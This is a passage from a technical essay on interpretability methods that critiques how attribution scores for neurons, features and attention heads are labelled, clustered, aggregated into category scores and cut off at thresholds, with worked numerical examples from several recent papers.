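input profile: x_t × ∂h/∂x_t, for each input token t

output profile: h × ∂L_j/∂h, for each candidate output j

Here h is the neuron's activation, x_t is the representation of token t, and L_j is the logit of output j. Both profiles use gradient times input. The input profile estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits.

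These profiles can capture influences that a reader would miss by looking only at the words near where a neuron fires. Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and measured which tokens drove their activations. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the input attribution came from tokens further back.

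To compare two neurons, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles. Cosine similarity is 1 for profiles with the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The algorithm replaces negative values with 0 and combines the two similarities, A for inputs and B for outputs:

similarity = average of 2AB / (A + B), over the prompts in which both neurons appear

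This is the harmonic mean, which is high only if both A and B are high. Suppose "Dallas" drives two neurons in much the same way, so A = 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" while the other suppresses it, so their output similarity, B, is −0.8. The simple mean is 0.05. Adding 1 and halving the result would make all such means non-negative, but it would raise this pair's score to 0.53. The harmonic mean gives the pair 0. Keeping such neurons in separate clusters matters because some clusters make the answer less likely. When Arora and colleagues set a cluster labelled "not[southern capitals]" to zero, the probability of "Austin" rose from 96.5% to 98.4%.

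ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. Arora and colleagues compared several versions on their dataset of capital-city questions. These are some of the results for 64 clusters:

| Method | Variation in cluster size | Silhouette | Pairs with opposite effects |
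|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Simple mean, negatives set to 0, normalised | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

The variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, and a high value usually means that one cluster contains most of the neurons. The silhouette runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. The last column gives the share of neuron pairs within a cluster whose effects have opposite signs on every output.

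The normalisation, which discourages very unequal clusters, makes the biggest difference, and the harmonic mean adds only a little. Even the chosen method has a silhouette score of 0.19, so many neurons are almost as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own, and a slightly different algorithm might well have grouped them differently. The similarity formula also gives 0 to any two neurons that never appear in the same prompt, so a neuron used to recall Texas and one used to recall California could serve the same function and still have no direct link.

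Birardi and Paulo found similarly soft boundaries when they clustered their own features by activation signature. Three criteria for choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13, whereas their rules define four roles. They then asked for four clusters and compared these with the roles using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and around 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.51 over all features, 0.60 for questions about company founders, and only 0.35 for state capitals, the topic on which they had developed the rules. They conclude that the four roles are a coarse version of a finer structure. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many categories a ranking should contain, and splitting the largest category in two can easily move it out of first place.

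In ADAG, the researcher sets the number of clusters by hand (64 for the capitals and 20 for the harmful advice about pills), and the algorithm sets their boundaries. One of the 64 clusters, labeled "Dallas Texas", merges the city in the prompt with the state that the model has to infer. We can't tell from this cluster's score how much of "Austin" came through Texas, because part of the score may belong to Dallas.

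Clusters also come without names, so Arora and colleagues have a language model write candidate descriptions from the average profiles, then have a language model predict the profiles from each description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. On eight hand-made categories for the Dallas question, the best of 20 machine-written descriptions scored 0.77 on average for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's descriptions scored 0.78 and 0.65. Arora and colleagues call the machine descriptions "vastly better" for outputs, but the comparison favors the machine because its best description was picked from 20 using the same test that compared it with the human's. For outputs, the same model also wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, and it may predict more accurately from its own wording.

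A cluster's name can be unreliable even when the cluster has a clear effect. Setting one cluster of 51 neurons to zero completely stopped the harmful answers about pills. Arora and colleagues label this cluster "urgent medication reminders" in a table but "medical pronouns" in the text, where they then suggest that it is responsible for following instructions in general. Readers would draw quite different conclusions about what the model was doing depending on which name they saw.

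### Language models as annotators

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, drop both the rules and the clustering. They give GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, five passages on which a feature fires and the tokens that it most promotes and suppresses, and ask for a short description. The same model then sorts the descriptions into groups in three phases:

1. It reads the 50 features with the most influence, and proposes and names groups for them.
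2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each to an existing group, leaves it ungrouped or, rarely, creates a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves features that are clearly in the wrong place.

A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05 to annotate, and one with around 585 features costs about $0.60. A person needs one to two hours to annotate a full graph. At these prices, Patel and colleagues could annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences just to look for interesting ones, and they treat the results as hypotheses.

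Two tests compared the groups with human annotations on 15 graphs from Gemma-2-2B. In feature detection, a language model gets a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and must find the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it gets ten passages and must find the five that activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Features per group | Feature detection | Text detection |
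|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

Both the human and the machine groups are much better than random, but I would not conclude from the feature detection column that the machine's groups are better than the human ones. GPT-5 mini built its groups by reading the feature descriptions, and feature detection measures whether those same descriptions fit together. A human annotator may have grouped features by their position in the graph or by their connections, which doesn't raise the score on this test. Text detection uses the original passages, and the machine's advantage there almost disappears.

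The wrong answers in both tests also come from ungrouped features. When the pipeline has sorted the whole graph, those are mostly features it found irrelevant, which are probably easy to tell apart from a group about Texas. This could explain part of the jump from 80.8% to 93.4%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge instead, the full pipeline still led in feature detection, scoring 84.9% against 58.3% for the human groups. In text detection, however, the human groups scored slightly higher with Haiku, at 72.0% against 70.9%.

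On 100 questions about capitals, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. In two others, the features were present but the pipeline missed them, and in one the graph contained no such features. But the annotator is given the prompt and the model's top three predictions, so it could infer from these alone that a question about Dallas goes through Texas. Patel and colleagues instruct it to take group names from the feature descriptions and not from the prompt, which should reduce the risk of it finding a group just because the prompt suggests one, but they don't report a run in which the annotator wasn't given the prompt.

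Other instructions affect the scores more directly. The annotator must leave almost all grammar and punctuation features ungrouped. This makes the graph easier to read, but a study based on these labels can't show that grammatical features contributed most. The 50 most influential features determine nearly all the groups, so later features mostly join existing ones. Extending the labels from the top 50 features to the whole graph raised the number of grouped features per graph from 27 to 208, but the number of groups only from 7.1 to 8.3.

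The share of units that the pipeline groups also depends on the type of unit. For the capitals, it grouped 60% of transcoder features but only 22% of MLP neurons. If we compare the "Texas share" of features with that of neurons and divide by grouped units only, we ignore 40% of the features and 78% of the neurons.

A feature's label also depends on the text the annotator sees. One feature in the Dallas graph fires on "capital" mostly in passages about loans and markets, so GPT-5 mini described it as "capital (economics)". On probe prompts about state capitals, the same feature would look like a plain "capital" feature. Birardi and Paulo defend labels based on probe prompts, arguing that a feature can have several meanings in general but only one in the prompts under study. I think they are right for a category score on one prompt, as long as nobody applies the label to other prompts.

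### Human coders and fixed schemes

People can also label units, and for small samples their labels are still the natural reference. Content analysts usually start by writing a codebook that defines each category, gives examples and sets rules for borderline cases, such as whether a feature that fires on "is" before "Austin" counts as "is" or "say Austin". Two or more coders then label the same units without seeing the attribution scores or each other's labels, and discuss their disagreements only afterwards. The same approach works for sentences, for example with the eight sentence functions that some researchers use for written reasoning.

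Human labels for attribution graphs have mostly come from a less formal process, in which the annotator decides on the categories while reading the graph. If only one person labels a graph, we can't tell how far another would agree. The labels are useful for comparison, but I would be careful about calling them correct.

Another approach is to fix the language of the labels but not the list of categories. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), Boggust, Ren and colleagues surveyed thousands of features by hand and built a small formal language from the patterns that recurred. A language model then writes the labels in this language. A label can stand for an exact string such as "color", any form of a word ("colors", "coloring"), or a group of words with related meanings ("red", "blue"). Labels can also specify a context or a sequence. For example, a label for color words in a political context would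 match the "Green" in "Green Party" but not the "green" in "green apple".

Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B and found descriptions in this restricted language roughly as accurate as ordinary ones, although the statistical support varied between measures and models. The labels were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two common methods. For category scores, I think their main advantage is that they distinguish the word "Texas" from the field of Texan places. Free-text labels that both contain "Texas" can hide that difference and put features that do different things in the same category.

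With any fixed scheme, we can measure how far two labellers agree. The plain percentage of agreement is too generous, because even two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the labellers agree. The chance level p_e is the agreement we would expect if each labeller assigned categories at random, using each category as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

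Suppose two coders sort 100 features into "Texas" and "other". Each calls 10 features "Texas", but they agree on only 3 of these. They also agree on 83 "other" features, so their total agreement is 86%. By chance, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22. If each coder had called half the features "Texas", the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. Studies of functional categories often involve a few features of interest among many others, so kappa can realistically be low even when total agreement is high.

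Kappa counts every unit equally, but units with larger attribution scores contribute more to a category score. If one feature supplies 3.0 of the 4.2 points for Texas, a disagreement about that feature matters more than disagreements about twenty weak ones. I would report agreement both unweighted and weighted by the size of each unit's attribution score. High agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than high agreement between a model and a person, because the two models may share the same biases.

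### How label errors change the shares

Suppose three categories A, B and C have true shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and every unit has the same score. A labeller gets 80% of the units in each category right and spreads the errors evenly over the other two. A keeps 48 of its 60 percentage points and gains 3 from B and 1 from C, so its measured share is 52%. The measured shares of B and C are 31% and 17%.

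With errors of this kind, each measured share equals 0.1 + 0.7 × the true share. This moves all shares towards one third but leaves their order unchanged. Small categories look bigger than they are, as with C, whose share rises from 10% to 17%. A true majority can also look like a minority, since a true share of 55% would be measured as 48.5%.

If the labeller instead makes only one kind of mistake and sends 40% of A to B, A's share falls to 36%, B's rises to 54% and C's stays at 10%. The labeller is still right about 76% of the units, almost as many as before, but now B comes first. In this example, B overtakes A once more than a quarter of A's units go to B. Kappa against the true labels is 0.65 for the evenly spread errors and 0.61 for the one-way errors, so we couldn't tell from accuracy or kappa that one labeller keeps A first and the other puts B first.

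If the labeller drops that 40% of A instead of sending it to B, the remaining shares are 47%, 39% and 13%. A still leads, but by 8 points instead of the true 30.

In practice, errors are likely to lean one way, because labelling schemes have default answers for doubtful cases. Patel and colleagues tell their annotator to prefer the plain concept when it is unclear whether a feature represents X or promotes it, so doubtful "say Austin" features tend to be labelled "Austin". Under Birardi and Paulo's rules, features that just miss the conditions for Say-X can fall into Review. These defaults are sensible ways to keep doubtful cases out of a category, but they can make output features look less important than they are.

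We can correct for labeling errors by carefully labeling a sample of units by hand and tabulating which categories the automatic labels confuse. If the sample shows that 40% of A goes to B and there are no other errors, we can divide A's measured 36% by 0.6 to get back to 60%, and subtract the added 24 points from B. This works only if the sample is large enough to estimate the error rates and the rates are similar for strong and weak units. It makes sense to check all the highest-scoring units by hand anyway, since there are usually few of them. If the leading category changes when we reassign units with doubtful labels, the data don't support a ranking.

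### Labels checked only against activations

A label can pass tests of agreement and still explain little about how the model works. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues later ran their annotator on about 200 addition problems in Gemma to see whether it would pick up similar structure. Of the 1,885 group names, 65% referred to surface tokens such as a particular digit, and 29% to producing a number. Only 12 referred to a mechanism of arithmetic.

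Yet on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection, well above the 10% and 50% expected from guessing. These scores show that the features in a group fire on similar text, but a group labeled "digit tokens" can meet that standard without explaining how the model adds. A category score built on such labels might attribute most of the answer to digit features, which is unsurprising for an addition problem.

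Birardi and Paulo report that Heap and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained transformers, the type of network behind these language models, with sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random. The standard scores for the quality of feature labels could be similar in both cases, even though a transformer with random weights has learned nothing about Texas or state capitals. One plausible explanation is that different tokens still produce different activations in a random transformer, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that responds to "Dallas", and the label "Dallas" will correctly predict when that direction is active.

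Such labels can still be correct. The feature does fire on "Dallas", which is enough for a claim about presence. But if labels also match activations well in an untrained network, a good match can't establish what the feature does in the computation. When activations are the only check, a name like "features that fire on text about Texas" is safer than "features that recall the state". A category score then describes how much came from features with a certain firing pattern, and readers don't mistake the name for a finding about the computation.

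Running the same labelling pipeline on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much of a label's score does not depend on training. Evidence for a functional name has to come from the features' effects, for instance from an experiment like Birardi and Paulo's, in which they swap one state's features for another's and check whether the answer changes to match.

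## Adding single scores up into a category score

Once every unit has a score and a label, we can calculate a score for each category. The same unit scores and labels can put three different categories first, depending on whether we add the scores, average them or ignore their signs.

### Sums, means and shares

There are five main ways to combine the scores. In the formulas below, n(C) is the number of units in category C, and n is the number of units in all categories together.

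- The signed sum, Σ a(i), adds the scores as they are. It measures how far the category as a whole pushed the output up or down.
- The absolute sum, Σ |a(i)|, ignores the signs. It measures how strongly the category's units pushed in either direction.
- The mean, Σ a(i) / n(C), is the contribution of an average member. We can also take the mean of the absolute scores.
- The share of total is the category's sum divided by the sum over all units. It is the right number for a claim that an output came "mostly" from one category.
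- The score relative to base rate is the share of total divided by n(C) / n. A value above 1 means that the category contributed more than its number of units would predict.

Suppose an attribution method gives 13 units for the Dallas prompt. The output-promoting units push towards "Austin", the relation units respond to "capital of", the entity units respond to places, and the format units respond to punctuation and sentence structure.

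| Category | Unit scores | Signed sum | Absolute sum | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Share of signed total | Relative to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-promoting | 0.30, 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.16** | 0.16 | 28% | **1.84** |
| Relation | 0.20, −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.01 | **0.19** | 2% | 0.12 |
| Entity | 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 33% | 1.42 |
| Format | 0.08, 0.08, 0.07, 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 | **0.42** | **0.42** | 0.07 | 0.07 | **37%** | 0.81 |

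Format has the highest signed sum, output-promoting the highest signed mean, and relation the highest mean absolute score. The last column is the category's signed mean divided by the mean over all units, so it ranks categories in the same order as the signed mean when the total is positive. Reporting both therefore adds no independent evidence.

Format has the largest sum because it has six units, although each is weak. This isn't necessarily a bias that needs correcting, because six small contributions count as much as one large one when we want to know where the total came from. But the sum depends on how finely we divide the categories. If we split format into "punctuation" and "sentence structure" with 0.21 each, entity has the largest sum, at 0.37.

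The mean depends on how finely the model's activity is divided into units. If a larger SAE replaces the output-promoting feature that scored 0.30 with three features that score 0.10 each, the category's sum is still 0.32, but its mean falls from 0.16 to 0.08, below entity's 0.12. If a labeller instead adds a third unit scoring 0.02 to the original pair, the sum rises but the mean falls to 0.113, also below entity's. Comparing means makes most sense for units of a similar kind, such as attention heads in the same model.

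The base rate has a similar problem, because it depends on which units we count. If the 13 units remain from a graph in which 30% of all features were output-promoting, the category's 28% share is slightly less than its size would predict. If we calculate the base rate from the 13 units alone, the same share looks almost twice as large as expected.

Relation comes last by signed sum because its two units nearly cancel, leaving 0.02. Two units that hardly matter could give the same sum. The absolute sum distinguishes these cases, but it could mislead readers into thinking that relation units did a lot to produce "Austin", when one of them worked against it. It's clearer to report the positive and negative parts separately, here 0.20 and −0.18.

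Some methods discard negative scores before adding them up. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* sets negative scores to zero and rescales the scores for each generated token so that they add up to 1. It does this to keep the totals stable and to prevent information from cancelling as influence passes along a chain of tokens. This is sensible for following long chains, but it changes the shares. In the table, relation has 2% of the signed total, 26% of the absolute total, and 15% if we set its negative score to zero. Signed shares can also be very misleading when large scores cancel. If two categories score 0.5 and −0.4, the total is 0.1, so the first has a share of 500%.

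### Interjections or nouns

Published studies of word classes show how much the choice of aggregate can matter. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) compared attribution scores with brain scans of people listening to stories. The study ran GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 on the same stories, ten words at a time, and scored how much each of the ten words contributed to predicting the next word. Interjections (words like "oh") had the highest average score in all three models, and adpositions (words like "of" and "in") had the lowest.

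In *Think or Step-by-Step?*, Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) studied seven instructions that people add to prompts, such as "Let's think step-by-step". They replaced each word with similar words, or removed it, and measured how much the answers changed. They then used a statistical test to find the words whose changes had a larger effect than running the same prompt again. Nouns were the largest group, making up between 47.4% and 65.9% of these significant words across four models.

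The first result is a mean and the second is a share of a count. A rare class can easily have the highest mean but a small total. If a story has 5 interjections with an average score of 3 and 200 nouns with an average score of 2, the interjection scores add up to 15 and the noun scores to 400.

The seven instructions are short enough that we can roughly correct the noun figure for its base rate. Of their 72 words, 14 are nouns, or 19 if we count "step-by-step" as a noun wherever it occurs. So nouns make up about 19% to 26% of all the words but about half to two thirds of the significant ones. They seem to be over-represented by a factor of roughly two to three, though a few repeated words such as "problem" and "translation" account for much of this.

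Even after this correction, the two studies aren't directly comparable. The seven instructions contain no interjections, so interjections couldn't have ranked first. The texts, models and unit scores also differ. Rahimi and colleagues measured how sensitive the next-word prediction is to each word, while Gohari Sadr and colleagues measured changes in the final answer or in the quality of a translation. The studies don't contradict each other, and neither supports a general claim that one word class matters most for language models.

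Neither study's scores have a sign. Rahimi and colleagues used the size of the gradient, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues counted any change in the answer, for better or worse. In one of their examples, GPT-4o mini became more accurate when they removed "step-by-step" from "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". A high score on their measure means that the answers depend on the word, but the word may be making them worse.

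### Removing a whole category

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also point out that changing one word at a time misses the joint effects of several words. The same is true of heads and features. To measure the joint effect of a category, we remove all its units together:

R(C) = F(actual run) − F(run with every unit in C set to its reference value)

If each unit added a fixed amount to the output, R(C) would equal the sum of the single-ablation scores. When the output is min(1, x1 + x2), where either feature can replace the other, the single scores add up to 0 but R(C) is 1.

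*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this gap in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output and backup heads partly replace them when they are missing. In the intact model, the right name scores 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the eleven heads one at a time lowers this margin by amounts that add up to 0.67, but removing them together lowers it by 1.30. Adding up the single scores would therefore credit these heads with about a quarter of the margin, although removing them together eliminates about half. For eleven random heads, the sum and the joint effect roughly agreed, so adding up single scores is least accurate when a category contains its own backups.

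*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also finds that removing a whole community of attention heads damages the model's ability to continue repeated text far more than the summed effects of removing each head alone. The paper treats this as a sign of redundancy, but a gap between single and joint effects can have a simpler cause if the output is yes or no.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models answering questions about images that conflict with what the models have learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, the researchers removed 21 heads that promote the learned answer. For 85.5% of the answers that changed, no single head's removal was enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The paper uses these figures to quantify redundancy, but removing single heads still lowered the learned answer's lead by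 0.2 to 1.7 logits.

Suppose an answer leads by a logit difference of 1.0, and two heads each contribute 0.6 to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays the same, but removing both changes it. The heads' effects on the lead add up exactly, and neither head is a backup for the other. Comparing single and joint effects on the logit difference is therefore a better test for redundancy than counting changed answers.

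The joint effect also depends on the reference value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that setting components to zero, to their mean or to values from another run applies different doses of the same intervention. On this account, the apparent self-repair after an ablation comes from a link between components that already existed, and the model doesn't react to the damage. The evidence comes from a single true-or-false task and may not apply to ordinary text generation, but it's still a good reason to report R(C) for more than one reference value before calling a category redundant.

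### Categories as players

The joint effects of the categories don't have to add up to the total either. If the Texas features and a memorised shortcut can each produce "Austin" without the other, both score 0, just as the two interchangeable features did.

A Shapley value with categories as players solves this accounting problem. It is the same average over all possible orders as for single units, except that each step switches on a whole category:

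φ(C) = average of F(C and the categories before it) − F(the categories before it)

In the Texas example, each category scores 0.5. The category scores always add up to the difference between the actual run and the reference run.

A category can be scored by calculating a Shapley value for every unit and adding up the values within the category. *groupShapley* (2021), a paper on prediction models in general, calls this sum the post-grouped Shapley value and shows that certain conditions must hold for it to equal the Shapley value calculated with groups as players. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) traces the difference to interactions among three or more units in different groups, since interactions between just two units cancel out.

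Suppose F = x1 × x2 × x3, where x1 and x2 are Texas features and x3 is a "say a capital" feature. The output needs all three, so each unit has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the Texas features add up to 2/3. If the players are the two categories instead, each gets 1/2, because the output needs both. If an SAE had divided Texas into nine features, all of them necessary, the sum for Texas would rise to 9/10, while its value as a category would still be 1/2. Treating categories as players therefore keeps a category from gaining credit just by having more units. The scores still depend on how the category boundaries are drawn, because splitting Texas into two categories would again give them 2/3 together.

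Treating each category as a single unit also takes far fewer runs. An exact calculation needs 2¹³, or 8,192, combinations for the 13 units in the table, but only 16 for the four categories. Eight categories would need 256, which is feasible for a single prompt. ADAG's 64 clusters would still require sampling.

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to text by letting users choose the segments that act as players. In the paper's example, GPT-4o mini correctly advises a customer who won't eat raw meat against a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. When the user treated each sentence as a player, the explanation scored 0.77 for fidelity, which measures how well the ranking of segments predicts changes in the answer as the tool removes or restores text. The score rose to 0.96 after the user separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish".

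A finer division can help explain one answer, but the user chose the new segments after seeing the first scores. In a comparison between categories, a researcher who did this could redraw the boundaries until the preferred category came first, so researchers need to fix the boundaries in advance.

### A case study in illusory patterns

Illusory pattern perception is the tendency to see a relationship that the evidence doesn't support. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and about 100 people per task for this tendency, then used category scores to explain the models' answers.

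In one task, participants read 39 statements about two groups of animals and choose a teammate from one of them. The larger group has 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportions are the same. People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, and the models 15% on average. A second task uses the same design with two companies. In a third, participants rate how likely two events are to be connected, such as a missed promotion and a burst of emails between a boss and a coworker. The scale runs from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

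Mai and colleagues ran three open models with and without a reminder in the prompt to find out what produces these answers. The reminder for the animal groups was to compare the proportions of positive statements, and the one for the connected events was to consider alternative explanations and weigh the evidence. With the reminder, Llama chose the smaller group 25% of the time, up from 17%, and its average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.90.

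The researchers then compared SAE features between the two versions. For each feature k, they added up its activation z over all the tokens, and for each category they added up the changes:

s_k = Σ |z_k(t)|, over all tokens t

ΔS(C) = Σ (average s_k with the reminder − average s_k without it), over all features k in C

This is a signed sum, but of changes in pooled activation, so a large shift is evidence of association at most.

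Mai and colleagues report the results as percentage changes, which can rank categories differently from ΔS. A category that rises from 10 to 15 gains 50%, while one that rises from 200 to 230 gains only 15%, although its shift is six times as large. In the animal task, activation for negative behaviours rose by 9.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 16.7% in Llama and 12.9% in Gemma. The ratio of positive to negative activation fell in all three, which Mai and colleagues interpret as attention moving towards the negative statements. The ratio was above 2, as expected from a prompt with 27 good deeds and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25.

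The more serious problem is that the reminder's own words may affect the score. The reminder instructs the model to label each statement as positive ("helpful/kind/responsible") or negative ("harmful/careless/irresponsible"), and features for bad behaviour probably fire on those words too. The formula includes every token of the prompt, and Mai and colleagues describe no step that excludes the reminder's tokens. Suppose the positive features total 225 and the negative ones 100, and the reminder's words add 12 to each. Negative activation then rises by 12% and the ratio falls from 2.25 to 2.12, which matches the reported pattern even if the model processes every statement exactly as before.

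The overlap is even closer for the connected events. The paper defines the category with the most important increase, "analytical framework", as features that track "analysis-oriented instructions for causal attribution". The reminder is such an instruction, so adding it to the prompt would raise the category's score even if the model's reasoning didn't change.

Mai and colleagues repeated the analysis with mean pooling, which divides each feature's total by the number of tokens, and found much the same results. Mean pooling corrects for the reminder's length but not for its content. It hardly changes the ratio of positive to negative activation, because the number of tokens cancels when we divide one mean by the other.

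Mean pooling can even create a shift in other categories. For example, a 200-token prompt might have a total activation of 20 for analytical features and 100 for scenario features. If a 50-token reminder adds 30 to the analytical total and nothing to the scenario total, mean analytical activation doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 and mean scenario activation falls from 0.50 to 0.40, although the activations on the original 200 tokens haven't changed.

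Scenario features also declined under the original sum pooling, which is harder to explain this way because extra tokens can't lower a sum of absolute values. The reminder comes before the scenario, so it can influence how the model processes the scenario's tokens, and the decline suggests that it did. The decline is better evidence of a change inside the model than the rise in analytical features is.

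The researchers also tried a placeholder reminder of about the same length, which asked only for a careful reading and a properly formatted answer. It produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the ratio and no comparable rise in analytical features. This makes length an unlikely explanation, but the placeholder doesn't mention harmful behaviour or weighing evidence, so it can't rule out the effect of those words. A better check would pool only over the tokens both versions share, namely the statements or the scenario.

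Finally, Mai and colleagues used steering to test whether the features affect the answers. They took the ten features with the largest absolute shifts and added their directions to the activations in proportion to those shifts. The models chose the smaller group more often (up from 17% to 35% in Llama), and Llama's average rating of the connected events fell from 5.94 to 4.48. These changes were larger than those the reminder itself produced.

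Ten features chosen at random, steered by their own shifts, also had a considerable effect in Llama. They raised the choice of the smaller group to 29%, two thirds of the full effect. With about 100 answers per condition, the difference between 29% and 35% could easily be chance. For the connected events, they lowered the rating to 5.31, a little under half of the full effect, so the selected features have a clearer advantage there. A random direction of the same strength had almost no effect in either task.

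These experiments show that steering along some of the shifted features can change the answers, but they don't test the claim about categories. The researchers chose the ten features by the size of their shifts, regardless of label, so the effect could come from analytical features, instruction features or a mixture. To test that claim, they would have to steer only the analytical features and compare the result with a matched control steered at the same strength.

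## How thresholds and top-k cut-offs change the ranking

Mai and colleagues steered the ten features with the largest shifts, but they could just as well have steered five or fifty. Many category scores depend on a similar choice of k: a researcher ranks the units by score, keeps the top k, and counts how many belong to each category. Counting is quick, and it suits scores that rank units well but have no meaningful sum, such as the learned scores from Matryoshka attribution. But the leading category can change with k.

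### One ranking, four leaders

The 13 units from the Dallas example show how easily this happens. In order of absolute score, the ranking starts with an output-promoting unit (0.30), followed by the two relation units (0.20 and 0.18, the second originally negative) and the three entity units (0.14, 0.12 and 0.11). The six format units come next, with scores from 0.08 down to 0.06, and the other output-promoting unit is last at 0.02. The top k contains this many units from each category:

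| k | Output-promoting | Relation | Entity | Format | Format units expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | **2** | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | **3** | 0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 4.6 |

Every category leads at one of these cut-offs, although the scores and labels stay the same throughout.

Format's lead at k = 10 is the least convincing. Since 6 of the 13 units are format units, ten units picked at random would include 4.6 of them on average, and format leads with fewer than that. The evidence for entity is stronger at k = 6, where the top six include all three entity units. Of the 1,716 ways to pick six units from 13, 120 include all three, so this would happen by chance about 7% of the time. By the same calculation, both relation units would land in the top three 3.8% of the time. These percentages apply only if the category and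 cut-off were chosen before looking at the ranking, because with four categories and 13 possible cut-offs, some combination will often look unusual by chance.

The leading category changes less often if we add up the absolute scores above the cut-off instead of counting units. Output-promoting leads at k = 1 and 2, relation from 3 to 11, and format only at 12 and 13. At k = 10, format's four units total 0.30, which ties it for last place. A count gives a unit scoring 0.07 the same weight as one scoring 0.30, so it is especially sensitive to k when many weak units come from one category.

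### Choosing where to cut

With a fixed threshold of 0.10, six of the 13 units remain and entity leads. If all 13 scores doubled, the same threshold would keep twelve units and format would lead, even though no unit's share of the total had changed. Scores do differ in scale between inputs. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) points out that token scores tend to shrink as sentences get longer, so the threshold of 0.1 in one earlier study is stricter for long sentences. A relative threshold reduces this problem. ADAG, for example, sets its cut-off at 0.5% of the sum of the top logits, so it scales with those logits.

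A fixed k doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it also doesn't adjust to how they are distributed. If one unit contributes nearly everything on a prompt, k = 10 adds nine units that hardly matter, and if thirty units contribute about equally, it arbitrarily leaves out twenty. A fixed k also covers a larger share of a short sentence than of a long one, which distorts comparisons between methods. For example, two methods that each select 10 of 12 tokens will agree on most of them whatever their scores.

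A cumulative share, such as 70% of the total, adapts to each prompt, so Birardi and Paulo's 95% rule keeps anywhere from 200 to 700 features. The ranking still depends on the cut-off. In our example, 10% of the absolute total takes one unit, 40% takes three, 70% takes six and 90% takes ten, which gives the same four leaders as before. When a study pools counts over many prompts, prompts with widely spread scores contribute more units. The rule also needs absolute scores, because the positive scores in the table add up to 1.31 but the signed total is 1.13, so a running total of the signed scores would pass 100% and then come back down.

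Kamp and colleagues (2023) chose k separately for each sentence and each attribution method. They used DistilBERT and the same sentence-pair task as in their later work on phrases. They counted a token as important if its score was higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the sentence's average, and they set k to the number of these peaks. Suppose the words of "The old ships sank near the port today" score 0.01, 0.20, 0.30, 0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.18 and 0.02. The average is about 0.10, and the two peaks are "ships" and "port". A fixed k of 2 would select "ships" and "old".

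The dynamic rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, while human annotators had marked about 4. Kamp and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of methods that selected each token, counting only tokens that at least one method selected. For gradient times input, the dynamic rule raised agreement with the other methods by 0.10 over a fixed k of 1, but by only 0.01 over a fixed k of 5. For integrated gradients, the gain was at most 0.04. Neither method gained anything over fixed values of k above 5.

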